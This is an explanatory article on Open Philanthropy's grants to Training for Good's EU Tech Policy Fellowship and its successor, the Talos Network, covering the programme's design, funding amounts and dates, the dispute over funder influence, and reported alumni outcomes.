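# Open Philanthropy's grants for Training for Good's EU Tech Policy Fellowship

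## What the fellowship was and who ran it

The EU Tech Policy Fellowship was a programme for recent graduates who wanted to work on European policy on artificial intelligence and other new technologies. It combined several weeks of part-time study, a training week in Brussels and, for some fellows, a paid placement of several months, usually at a think tank. Training for Good, a small non-profit, created it and ran the first edition in 2022. In 2024 a new organisation, the Talos Network, took over the programme, which became the Talos Fellowship.

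Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, supported the fellowship as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

### Training for Good's first year

Training for Good came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, a British charity that trains would-be founders and gives them seed money to start new non-profits. Its three co-founders, Cillian Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson, went through the 2021 incubation programme together. According to the launch notice, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2021), they received $175,000, the largest of five seed grants that year. (Open Philanthropy was among the funders whom Charity Entrepreneurship thanked for the $537,000 behind the five grants.)

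The new organisation meant to serve the effective altruism movement, a community of people who try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. The organisation's founders thought the movement had more money than people with the skills to spend it well, and many members who could not find a concrete way to help. Training was supposed to fix both problems. The plan for the first year had four pilots, none of which was a fellowship in Brussels: salary negotiation for people who earn in order to donate, careers in the civil service, a retreat for experienced executives, and grantmaking.

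By November 2022 Training for Good had tried about seven programmes and dropped six. They were a varied lot:

- Impactful Policy Careers, a planning course for people considering policy work, which ran once over two days and once over four weeks
- the Red Team Challenge, in which 35 people in ten teams looked for flaws in influential effective altruist ideas
- Negotiating for Good, the salary course, also with 35 participants
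- Impact Grantmaking, a six-week course for about ten people
- Capacity Ventures, a three-day online bootcamp for aspiring entrepreneurs
- subsidised coaching for 20 leaders and promising individuals

Training for Good judged its grantmaking pilot largely unsuccessful, because most participants had no money to grant. It was unsure whether the salary course had done any good on balance, since better-paid participants might stay in their current jobs when a direct job would have suited them more.

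Training for Good kept the fellowship because it considered the programme much more valuable than everything else it had run that year. Placing people straight into organisations removed several steps between the training and a job. The team would also be able to see within about six months whether fellows were getting full-time offers. The work suited the founders because it required good candidates, willing hosts and competent logistics more than deep expertise in AI policy. They decided to run only fellowships from then on, and added one for journalists, the Tarbell Fellowship.

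Training for Good announced this decision while the first fellows were still in the middle of their placements, so nobody could yet know how many would get jobs. By Training for Good's own account, Impactful Policy Careers, one of the six dropped programmes, had also led to several job changes. Former trainees and interns took it over. The choice looks like a reasonable bet on a promising format, but it was not based on a measured comparison between programmes.

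### Why train people for Brussels

Announcing the 2022 edition, Training for Good wrote that many strong candidates never applied for technology policy roles because they lacked application skills, contacts or confidence, and that others could not afford a few months of poorly paid exploration. The fellowship's stipend and placement were meant to get them past these obstacles and into a first job, since someone who starts at 24 may have decades in which to be useful. The placement would also let people find out whether they disliked policy work before committing to a career in it.

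None of this is specific to AI or to Europe. Training for Good made the case for Europe more fully that November, when it announced the 2023 edition. It argued that AI might pose a global catastrophic risk, that governments would have to manage it, and that people worried about AI safety were neglecting the EU as a place to work. It listed four things a fellow might go on to do: write technical standards under the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, then still under negotiation), work on its enforcement, influence the last stage of the negotiations and later revisions, or help with international cooperation on matters such as export controls.

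These jobs may matter outside Europe because of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond the EU. A company that must meet an EU standard to sell in Europe often finds it simpler to meet the same standard everywhere, and legislators in other countries may then copy a rule that their own firms already follow. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Training for Good's draft syllabus, *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, uses as its case study. *Training for Good*, a profile of the organisation by its incubator, Charity Entrepreneurship, makes the strongest claim, that former fellows would help shape European AI policy and so influence regulation in the US and UK.

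For this to work, a fellow has to get a relevant job, the job has to carry some influence over the law or its enforcement, and the law has to have effects outside the EU. A programme can observe whether a fellow gets the job, but influence on a law is much harder to trace to one junior official or researcher, and the law's effects abroad depend on companies and governments that the fellowship doesn't work with. Training for Good acknowledged part of this in 2022, when it called enforcement of the AI Act a prerequisite for any Brussels effect. Three years later, Talos Network's donation appeal, *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, reported that the effect seemed to be under way, with the Act influencing some US state legislation and AI companies adjusting their internal processes to European standards. If that is right, it supports the choice of Europe but doesn't show how much any fellow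 contributed.

### The programme step by step

Only EU citizens could apply. Training for Good referred people who wanted something similar in the US to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, so a similar American programme already carried the funder's name. In 2022, applicants filled in a form by 19 April, did a test task of one to two hours, and then had a 30- to 60-minute interview with Training for Good and the prospective host. The 2023 selection process was longer, with a round of smaller tasks, a two-hour task and a personality test before the interview.

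According to Talos Network (2024), the fellowship received 32 applications in 2022 and nearly 1,000 for the spring 2025 cohort. The first cohort had 12 fellows, so more than a third of applicants got in.

Fellows then studied online and part-time. The 2022 plan was for six weeks from mid-July, with about four hours of reading and a one-hour discussion each week. The draft syllabus allowed about 60 hours for the reading group and the Brussels week together. Of those hours, 60% were for AI governance, which included discriminatory algorithms, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), military uses and the semiconductor market. Another 20% were for EU institutions and law-making, with the AI Act as a worked example, and the remaining 20% were for cybersecurity.

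Fellows then met in Brussels for a week of workshops, guest lectures and networking, with travel, food and accommodation covered. The 2023 plan had two such weeks. In June, fellows would get to know the "Brussels bubble" and set goals. In September, they would draft a policy proposal based on what they had read over the summer.

After Brussels, fellows on the placement track (called "track 1" until 2024) worked full-time for a host organisation. Training for Good matched them with hosts based on their skills and the hosts' needs. Hosts interviewed candidates and had a say in the match. Each fellow was to have at least one defined task and to join team meetings, either on site or remotely. In 2022 the stipend was expected to be €1,250 to €1,750 a month for up to four months, or at most about €7,000. Under the 2023 terms, it was €1,750 to €2,250 a month for up to six months, or at most €13,500.

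Fellows on the training track ("track 2") had no placement. They got career workshops, comments on their CVs, interview practice and introductions to mentors to help them get jobs in the European Commission, party politics or similar areas. In 2022 and 2023 they could also receive a one-month stipend while they applied for jobs. The short announcement for 2024 listed a stipend only for the placement track.

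### The 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions

The format changed every year. Apart from the numbers of fellows, the table shows what the organisers announced in advance.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 5 months, July to December | Up to 8 months, June to February | 7 months; January to July for the winter cohort |
| Brussels training | One week | Two separate weeks | 10 days for the winter cohort, a week for the summer cohort |
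| Placement | About 3 months | About 5 months | 4–6 months |
| Monthly stipend on placement | €1,250–1,750 | €1,750–2,250 | Up to €2,250 (winter); €2,000 (summer) |
| Eligibility | EU citizens | EU citizens with at least a bachelor's degree | Mainly graduates; strong preference for EU citizens (summer) |
| Cohorts in the year | One | One | Two |
| Fellows | 12 | Roughly 18, by subtraction | More than 30 expected |

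In the first two announcements, Training for Good thanked other funders: the Long Term Future Fund for 2022 and the EA Infrastructure Fund for 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes a seven-month programme, which fits the 2024 format but not the earlier two.

Near the end of 2023, Training for Good's *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead* put the total so far at about 30 fellows. Subtracting the first 12 leaves about 18 for 2023, but 30 is a round number and may include people already chosen for January 2024. According to the same notice, Training for Good doubled the programme to two cohorts a year before the results of an evaluation were out, because the early signs looked good. By late 2024 Talos Network counted 66 graduates in all, which is consistent with the growth Training for Good had expected.

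Plans and practice differed in small ways. Training for Good announced a six-week study group for 2022 and afterwards described eight weeks of sessions. Placements planned for about three months lasted four. For winter 2024, Jan-Willem (2023) promised a 10-day summit in Brussels in *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open*, but the hiring notice a few months later gave its dates as 26 February to 1 March, which is five days. These differences matter little for judging the programme, but they are a reason not to treat an announcement as a record of what fellows received.

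### The first cohort and its hosts

Training for Good's November 2022 update gives the most exact account of an early cohort. Of the twelve fellows who had started, six were then on four-month placements at European think tanks, and four had received support with applications to the European Commission and other organisations. The other two were pursuing different goals, including a Stanford PhD student who wanted to bridge research and policy.

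Elsewhere in the same post, Training for Good wrote twice that it had placed seven fellows in think tanks. The groups of six, four and two already account for all twelve fellows, so either the seventh is in one of the other groups, perhaps as a fellow whose placement had ended or had not begun, or the number is a mistake. Training for Good does not explain the difference in the post, so the number of fellows with a placement could be six or seven. The incubator's profile, from about autumn 2023, gives 13 placements in total, so the 2023 edition probably added six or seven.

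After the study sessions and the Brussels week, fellows were asked whether they would recommend the programme to someone in their position, and they gave an average score of 4.9 out of 5. They answered before the placements had finished, and people tend to give generous ratings just after a free and sociable week in Brussels. The score is decent evidence that the teaching was well organised, but it is little evidence of how the programme affected careers.

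Training for Good named four hosts for fellows in 2022: The Future Society, an international non-profit active in EU policy; the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank; the NL AI Coalition, a Dutch public-private partnership that works at national level; and the German Marshall Fund, which has its headquarters in Washington and offices in several European capitals, including Brussels and Berlin. Training for Good did not publish which office took which fellow, and it allowed remote placements, so its posts don't show how many of the first cohort were based in Brussels. The hosts Talos Network listed in 2025 are more clearly spread out, with the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Interface in Berlin and the OECD's AI policy observatory in Paris alongside the Brussels think tanks.

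There is no sign that any early fellow had a placement inside a government or an EU institution. The closest among the 2022 hosts was the NL AI Coalition, in which the Dutch government takes part. In the programme, the Commission was an employer to which training-track fellows might apply. In late 2024 Talos Network had 17 placements at think tanks and still listed placements in EU institutions among the new streams it hoped to launch. In a funding appeal a year later, it listed governments among the places where it put fellows, but it also asked new donors for €200,000 to open up government placements, saying that public bodies can be wary of staff paid entirely by one American funder.

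## The grants: amounts, dates and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Training for Good, totalling $461,069, for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, a seven-month programme that helps fellows start careers focused on emerging technologies. The money was for two cohorts and for general operating support, which an organisation can spend on any of its costs. Open Philanthropy filed the grants under potential risks from advanced AI, one of its focus areas, and published only three sentences about them.

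Open Philanthropy did not publish the size of each grant, the years of the two cohorts, its reasons for funding them or any later evaluation. The two grants may have funded one cohort each, but they could just as well be a programme grant and an operating grant, or an award and a later top-up.

The public description may be short because the grants were small by the funder's standards. According to Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?*, the foundation has no full-time staff and relies on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, for research and recommendations. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, more than a thousand times the total for Training for Good's fellowship.

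Training for Good's announced costs allow a rough estimate of what $461,069 could buy. If 15 of the fellows expected in 2024 had taken six-month placements at the top rate of €2,250 a month, their stipends would have cost about €200,000. In December 2023, Training for Good was also advertising for an executive director at €70,000–90,000 a year and a programme lead at €55,000–75,000. Stipends and salaries together come to about €350,000, or roughly $375,000 at 2024 exchange rates, before travel, accommodation in Brussels and overheads. So the two grants were about the right size for one year with two cohorts, and probably left little for Training for Good's other work. (The 15 placements are an assumption, and there is no public budget to check this against.)

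### Who paid for the first two editions

The Long Term Future Fund gave $68,750 to support about ten trainees in the 2022 edition. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant data, dates the grant to July 2022, when the first fellows were due to start studying. The grant comes to just under $7,000 per trainee, close to the maximum stipend that year, so it may have covered little besides stipends.

The EA Infrastructure Fund gave more, in grants of about $114,000 and $593,000. Longterm Wiki dates the larger grant to October 2022 and describes it as a 12-month budget. It covered salaries for the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff, and stipends to help trainees enter careers in AI governance, journalism and other fields, so only part of it can have gone to the EU fellowship.

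Both funds pool money from donors and regrant it, and Good Ventures was one of the donors. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its US tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, lists five payments for the two funds, totalling about $10.8 million. One payment of $4.9 million was for the EA Infrastructure Fund alone, and the other four, together worth $5.9 million, were for both funds.

Open Philanthropy's recommendations directed money to the funds that paid for the early fellowship. It is impossible to say how much of that money reached the fellowship, because it was pooled and some of the payments to the funds may have come after the grants to Training for Good. The early grants are some evidence that other grantmakers thought the programme worth funding, but weaker evidence that it could have survived without Good Ventures' money.

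Training for Good is not among the organisations that Good Ventures paid in that tax year, though this doesn't quite prove that it received nothing directly. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Trustees’ Annual Report for the year ended 31 March 2024* (2024) describes an arrangement with Players Philanthropy Fund, a US charity that provides bank accounts in which newly incubated projects can receive donations. A grant to one of these projects could therefore appear in a tax return under the US charity's name.

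Good Ventures Foundation made seven payments to Players Philanthropy Fund that year, for essay contests, a consulting network, a database of AI incidents, research on misalignment in language models and creating new animal charities. None matches the fellowship, so Good Ventures probably did not support it directly before July 2023.

### The separate grant for journalists

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy supported Training for Good's other fellowship, the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for early-career journalists who want to cover emerging technologies, especially AI. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* lists the grant at $999,000. The grant also let a current fellow stay longer and gave Training for Good general operating support. Open Philanthropy filed it under a different focus area, for building the community of people who work on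 global catastrophic risks.

Open Philanthropy's earlier version of the grant page listed the amount as $575,000. Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in February 2025 but does not explain the extra $424,000. The rest of the description is the same in both versions, so it is unclear whether the increase was for more journalists, a longer programme or more operating support.

This grant makes it impossible to give an exact total for the policy fellowship. Training for Good ran both programmes, and operating support can pay for things they shared, such as bookkeeping or a founder's salary. Some of the $999,000 may have helped the fellowship, and some of the $461,069 may have helped the journalists. The two amounts add up to $1,460,069, but that is the total for Training for Good as an organisation. The safer figure for the fellowship under Training for Good is $461,069, though the true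 amount could be somewhat lower or higher.

### Which cohorts the money paid for

Open Philanthropy's grant entry on the Good Ventures site has an award date of January 2025. By then the Talos Network had taken over the fellowship and renamed it. Either Training for Good received money for a programme it had already handed over, or the listed date is much later than the actual funding. The answer determines which fellows the grants could have helped.

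There is a good case that the money came earlier and paid for the two cohorts of 2024. If the EA Infrastructure Fund's 12-month budget started when the grant was made, it would have run out around October 2023. Training for Good then had to pay for a cohort starting in January 2024 and another in the summer. In its December 2023 hiring post, Training for Good wrote that it was "primarily funded by Open Philanthropy at present" and had enough money to keep the project going until about December 2024, which would have covered most or all of both cohorts.

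The description of the grants also fits 2024, the first year with two cohorts and a seven-month format. Open Philanthropy used the fellowship's old name and paid its old operator, which would make sense if it agreed to the grants before the handover.

The hiring post is not conclusive, though, because Open Philanthropy had made the Tarbell grant three months earlier, and that grant alone could have made it Training for Good's main funder. The grant's operating support could also have provided some of the runway, but it is less likely to have provided all of it. The grant was mainly for a journalism programme, Open Philanthropy first listed it at $575,000, and a year of two enlarged policy cohorts would have cost several hundred thousand dollars on the estimate above.

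The simplest argument that the grant was actually awarded in January 2025 is that the funder gives that date. Good Ventures says it dates published grants by when it "officially committed" to provide the money, so the date shouldn't just be the day someone updated a website. The grant also appears near several with 2025 in their titles in Open Philanthropy's own list, including one for AI fellowships at ERA, but this adds little if both sites took the date from the same record, which seems likely.

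The timing is also plausible for a new award. If the fellowship's funding ran out in December 2024, it would have needed more money around January 2025. The seven-month length doesn't by itself rule out cohorts in 2025. When the Tarbell amount changed in February 2025, the award date stayed at September 2023. The funder could evidently keep an old date on a revised entry, so a dating mistake on the other grant is less likely.

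The choice of recipient counts against this reading. Open Philanthropy had already given Talos its own general support in July 2024, so if it wanted to fund the next two cohorts in January 2025, it would naturally have paid Talos, as it did in April. It could still have paid Training for Good for a reason related to the handover, such as covering costs that Training for Good had already incurred, but there is no public evidence of this.

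Both accounts could also be partly right. The entry combines two grants under one date, so Open Philanthropy may have made the first in 2023 and the second in January 2025. Good Ventures pays some grants over several years, so even a correct award date doesn't always show when the recipient got the money.

Most or all of the $461,069 probably paid for the two 2024 cohorts. This is an inference from the funding gap, the hiring post and the format of the programme, and the official date counts against it. Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2024, available through ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, would be a more direct test. If it lists a payment for the EU fellowship, money arrived before the official award date. If it doesn't, a January 2025 award becomes more likely, although Good Ventures could also have paid through an intermediary or after June 2024.

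### The grants to Talos

Open Philanthropy later recommended larger sums for the new organisation, the Talos Network. The first was $662,378 for general support in July 2024, followed by two more general support grants totalling $1,493,840 in April 2025. The July 2024 date comes from the Good Ventures page for the later pair, which refers to earlier support that month. Both entries are in the AI-risk focus area, and neither includes a budget or an evaluation.

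| Listed date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Training for Good | $999,000, first listed as $575,000 | Tarbell Fellowship and general operating support |
| July 2024 | Talos Network | $662,378 | General support |
| January 2025, but probably paid earlier | Training for Good | $461,069 in two grants | Two cohorts of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship and general operating support |
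| April 2025 | Talos Network | $1,493,840 in two grants | General support |

Without the Tarbell grant, Open Philanthropy's grants for this work total $2,617,287. About 82% of that went to Talos, and the rest went to Training for Good in two grants. Some of the total may have paid for activities other than the fellowship, since Talos received general support. For comparison, Good Ventures Foundation paid $11.8 million in the year to June 2023 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs technology policy fellowships in Washington.

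In its 2025 funding appeal, Talos wrote that most of its budget had historically come from Coefficient Giving, via Good Ventures. There is no public sign of a further Coefficient Giving grant to Talos in 2026. The only grant on record from that year is $129,000 for the Talos Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute announced the grant in July in *Talos Network* (2026).

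## How the Talos Network took over the fellowship

In December 2023 Training for Good advertised for an executive director to launch the Talos Institute, a separate organisation that would take over the EU Tech Policy Fellowship in 2024. It took the name from the bronze automaton that guarded Europa in Greek myth, but was open to the new director proposing another. The director would be a founder in most respects and could hire a team and expand Talos beyond the fellowship. Training for Good suggested careers advice, events for serving policymakers, placements in biosecurity and an in-house think tank, but said it didn't know how promising any of these were.

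The search does not seem to have produced a lasting director. About a year later, Training for Good co-founder Cillian Crosson was running Talos as interim executive director. He was about to leave to focus on Tarbell, the organisation that had grown out of the fellowship for journalists, and Talos was looking for a chief executive for 2025. It is unclear whether the first search failed or Training for Good hired someone who soon left.

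By then Training for Good had split into Talos and Tarbell. David Conrad wrote in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that each had a budget of more than $1.5 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy's $461,069 probably paid for the 2024 cohorts. If so, it covered less than a third of Talos's budget for the year.

The fellowship kept its old name into the spring of 2024, when applications for the summer cohort closed. By 1 September, Opportunities for Youth, a website that reposts calls for applications, was advertising the "Talos Fellowship, previously known as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship" (*Apply Now*, 2024). The organisation had meanwhile become the Talos Network.

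Conrad probably leads Talos now. He worked at Boston Consulting Group and AI Safety Camp before becoming Talos's talent lead, a role he held in late 2024. Happenstance's *David Conrad* lists him as managing director in mid-2026, but this profile is machine-generated and therefore weak evidence. A managing director can also work alongside a chief executive, so the title doesn't show how the second search ended.

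### What Talos inherited and how it grew

The programme changed little at first. Talos kept the format and some of the first hosts, and in late 2025 it still listed the Centre for European Policy Studies and The Future Society as hosts. It wrote then that many partners had accepted fellows in every cohort since 2022. Training for Good named only four hosts for that first year, so "many" can hardly mean more than a few. Open Philanthropy remained the main funder.

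The staff changed more. Conrad listed six people in late 2024, and only one of them, Crosson, was a founder of Training for Good. Francesca Sheeka, who held the programme-lead job advertised a year earlier, had been an AI policy analyst at the OECD. Chiara Gerosa, the fellowship director, had advised the British government's technology department on AI policy.

The fellowship also grew quickly. The call for the summer 2024 cohort added an international specialisation for people who wanted to work on cooperation between countries, and by late 2025 Talos named 13 host organisations. In late 2024, Talos planned to take 35 to 40 fellows over its next two cohorts. Nearly 1,000 people applied for spring 2025, so it had room for about 2% of them, compared with more than a third of applicants in 2022.

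Some of the growth in applications probably came from the surge of public interest in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. General opportunity sites were also reposting the call. The growth shows that many more people had heard of the fellowship, but not how many were strong candidates.

### The funding gap of late 2024

Talos wanted to spend about $2.9 million in 2025 on the next two cohorts, a new chief executive and a new stream of placements outside think tanks, but it had not raised most of the money. According to Talos Network (2024), its existing funds would last only until January, and it would have to consider pausing its work if it could not raise a significant sum within two months.

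Talos told donors that $18,000 would pay for one more placement. That figure covers only the added cost once somebody has paid for the staff, the teaching and the Brussels summit (which alone cost $60,000). Dividing the whole budget, which also includes the planned expansion, by 35 to 40 fellows gives roughly $73,000 to $83,000 each. The higher figure is closer to what Open Philanthropy was funding, because general support pays for the organisation as a whole.

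Talos's appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask the public for grants, raised nothing. Talos also posted nearly the same appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking readers to transfer money directly to its bank account. It has not published how much it received this way, so small donors may have given some money.

One larger donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and who gives money with advice from panels of outside recommenders. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $123,000 from him for Talos. The main six-person panel recommended nothing for Talos and $507,000 for Tarbell. Talos's grant was based on a smaller panel's recommendation and a calculated average of all the recommenders' views. The main panel may have thought less of Talos, or may have expected Open Philanthropy to fund it.

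Open Philanthropy's two grants of April 2025 were much larger and equaled just over half of the planned budget. With Tallinn's grant, the total comes to about 56%. Talos may have got the rest from private donors or reserves, or it may have spent less than it planned.

It is unclear who funded the fellowship between January and April. The spring cohort went ahead, since Mason-Williams, in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, recalls discussing the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model. Tallinn's money could have covered a few weeks or months, but so could the $461,069 grant to Training for Good, if Open Philanthropy did award it in January 2025.

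### Senior fellows and an incubator

Talos budgeted €2.5 million for 2026, again about $2.9 million at the exchange rate of late 2025. It had nearly doubled its budget between 2024 and 2025 and now planned to hold spending steady. It expected about 80% of the money to come from previous donors.

Part of the budget was for a new Policy Leaders Programme. Talos argued that experienced people could go straight into senior posts or start new organisations, but changing career is harder for them than for graduates. The organisations that host its fellows had also said in early conversations that they were short of senior people. Talos called the idea untested and accepted that these fellows might be less useful than it hoped.

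Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) lists the terms for autumn 2026. People with at least eight years' experience could apply for a 12-month placement paying €5,000 a month in Brussels, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere. People with at least twelve years could take only the training and use it in the jobs they already had. Both groups would study online for about ten hours a week from 10 September to 22 October and spend a week in Brussels in early October.

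A year at €5,000 a month comes to €60,000. Talos had told donors a few months earlier that €50,000 would fund one senior placement, so either the pay went up or the estimate was too low. Talos priced six-month junior placements at €20,000 each. Even at €50,000, a senior placement costs two and a half times as much as a junior one, but only €10,000 more than two junior placements, which also cover a year.

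In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network described the programme as growing after a strong first pilot, but gave no figures. Nobody who began a 12-month placement in 2026 could have finished it by then, so "strong" presumably refers to the applicants, the training or the early months of work.

The same advertisement was for someone to build an incubator, which would give people money and advice to found new AI policy organisations in Europe. Charity Entrepreneurship had done much the same for Training for Good in 2021. Talos was already testing the incubator idea on a special track of the fellowship and planned a separate intensive cohort for February 2027. The incubator would also take Talos beyond its original purpose, since it had mainly prepared people for jobs at existing organisations.

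### Reliance on one American funder

Talos has tried to find other large funders, but there is little public evidence that it has succeeded so far. In the 2023 job advertisement, Training for Good mentioned connections to European philanthropists who might fund the new organisation. Talos hoped to have at least five major foundations each giving more than $1 million a year by 2030. In late 2025 it was still trying to raise large grants from European foundations.

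The only grants to Talos from other institutional donors on public record are $123,000 from Tallinn and $129,000 from the Future of Life Institute, together about a tenth of all recorded grants to Talos. Tallinn's 2026 awards, listed on the Survival and Flourishing Fund site, include $807,000 for Tarbell and nothing for Talos. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures co-funded many awards in that round, so a grant from it might not have been fully independent.

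Talos would have to shrink or close if Coefficient Giving lost interest. But Talos has put more emphasis on another problem, which is that governments and some think tanks may not accept fellows paid entirely by one American donor. It gave this as the reason for its €200,000 appeal and called it probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement.

The evidence for this is thin. Talos wrote that early signs suggested the source of funding mattered, though not for every role, and it didn't name an institution that had turned a fellow away. It was also asking for money at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. The value of solving the problem is uncertain too. Talos called government placements arguably the most valuable it could add, but elsewhere in the same appeal it said it was unclear whether they did more good than placements at think tanks.

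The Future of Life Institute's grant is worth more than half of the €200,000, but it may not reassure a wary ministry. The institute is also based in the US and campaigns on AI policy, and it hosts Talos fellows itself. A grant from a European foundation with no position on AI risk would better address the concern that Talos describes.

### The dispute over funder influence

More broadly, critics of Open Philanthropy worry that one donor's view of AI could shape the law through the people whose salaries it pays. POLITICO reported on this in 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked in US Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It does not mention Training for Good or its fellowship.

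Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told POLITICO that attention to speculative disasters would draw lawmakers away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licences for advanced AI, which some people in this network supported, would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight, saw a conflict of interest because fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money were helping to write rules for the AI industry, while Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

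Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who didn't share its concerns. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would cost the big companies more than their smaller rivals. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. He added that government was short of technical experts, and that without them officials would depend more on company lobbyists. Several congressional offices said that their own staff supervised the fellows and made the decisions.

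Not all of this applies in Brussels. Most Talos placements have been at think tanks, so Stretton's objection to privately paid staff drafting laws applies less directly, though it would apply more if Talos succeeded in placing fellows in governments. Talos also seems to disclose more. It has said publicly who pays for most of its work. *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, a notice from the Centre for Future Generations, which hosts fellows, introduces individual fellows and describes the programme they came from.

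Talos cannot give Zwetsloot's answer about selection, though, because it does not claim to be neutral about which risks matter. In its 2026 advertisement, Talos said it looks for "mission-aligned people who take frontier AI risk seriously" and helps them become policy entrepreneurs. People who share its view of AI will see this as sensible recruitment, but Raji's criticism applies to it fairly directly.

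The same donors also support some of the hosts. In the round in which Talos received $123,000, Tallinn funded The Future Society, SaferAI, Pour Demain and the Simon Institute, all of which Talos later named as hosts. A fellow's stipend and the host's budget can therefore come partly from the same person. This makes the hosts a less independent check on the programme, though it doesn't show that anyone dictated what a fellow wrote.

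In March 2026, Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, that many officials in the safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office had links to effective altruism. He thought their concern with catastrophe competed with an older tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights, and could affect how the office treats AI companies. His public summary does not mention Talos.

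Talos's alumni include AI Office staff, so some of the officials Bertuzzi had in mind may have been fellows, but there is no public evidence that they were. A unit responsible for AI safety would also tend to attract people who worry about severe risks, whoever paid for their first job in policy.

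## What became of the fellows and how much the grants can be credited

By the organisers' own count, about 70% of former fellows have gone on to jobs in AI policy or AI safety. The organisers have published figures several times, each time for a different group of people.

| When | Outcome reported | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 13 fellows placed at think tanks | About 30 fellows | Charity Entrepreneurship for the placements, Training for Good for the total |
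| Late 2024 | A majority of the 2022–23 alumni in AI policy roles | About 30 of the 66 graduates | Talos Network |
| November 2025 | 58 people (70%) in roles contributing to AI policy or safety | 83 alumni | Talos Network |
| 2026 | "Over 70%" in roles that shape AI safety policy | Presumably all 130 alumni | Talos Network |

The 13 placements were part of the programme, which paid the fellows' stipends, so they don't show where the fellows worked afterwards. In summer 2023 Training for Good thought it was too soon to draw strong conclusions, because a career transition can take 18 months or more. It expected to move four to eight people into full-time AI governance jobs in Europe that year, but there is no published figure for how many it moved.

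Talos wrote in the summary of its late 2024 appeal that most of its 66 graduates were in influential AI governance positions, but further down it made a similar claim only about the 2022–23 alumni. Subtracting the first 30 fellows from 66 leaves 36, about two cohorts, so the total probably included summer 2024 fellows whose placements ran until January 2025. That makes the narrower claim easier to believe.

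### Who is missing from the 83

Talos also describes an alumni network of over 100 people in the post that gives the figure of 58 out of 83. It does not explain the difference, but the cohort sizes suggest that the larger number includes fellows who were still on placement. Mason-Williams was one of 20 fellows in spring 2025, and adding those 20 to the earlier 66 makes 86. The next fellows were still on placement in November, since three of them had joined the Centre for Future Generations only in October. Another cohort of about 20 would bring the total to just over 100.

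So the 83 are probably almost everyone who had finished by mid-2025, and leaving out people still on placement is reasonable. About three people remain unexplained, and if none of them had a relevant job, the share would fall only to 67%. If the people left out were instead older alumni who had lost touch with Talos, the share could be as low as 58%.

The definition of a relevant role may matter as much. Mason-Williams stayed in a PhD programme after the fellowship, wrote a paper on reproducibility in AI research for a workshop on technical AI governance, and now helps organise events for Talos alumni in London. The fellowship clearly affected this work, but Mason-Williams did not change jobs. Talos could reasonably count this as a transition or not, and each such decision moves the result by more than a percentage point. It is also unclear whether someone who already worked in AI policy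 can count as a transition.

The 2026 figure is harder to check because Talos gave only a percentage, not the number of people. If it covers all 130 alumni, more than 91 have relevant jobs, at least 33 more than in November 2025. This is possible, but some of those people would have finished their placements only a few months earlier. Talos may also have calculated the percentage for an older group and put it next to the new total.

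### Where the alumni work

Some Talos alumni work at the European Commission's AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), the OECD and national parliaments. Others work at think tanks such as RAND Europe and the Centre for European Policy Studies, or at AI safety organisations such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. Talos does not publish how many work at each.

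Several of these employers also host placements, so some fellows probably stayed on where they had been placed. Talos says many placements turn into full-time jobs but gives no number. The number would be useful because the link between the programme's money and a job is clearest when a host hires its own fellow.

Alumni also helped found the KIRA Center, the Arq Foundation and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. One founded a start-up working on the safety of AI chips, and one co-chaired a working group on the code of practice under the AI Act. In 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship mentioned a fellow who had written for *The Economist* with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, and had co-founded an AI think tank that worked with the UN. None of these posts names the fellows, so one person could account for several of the achievements. The posts also don't make clear whether the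 founders got their ideas, contacts or money through the fellowship.

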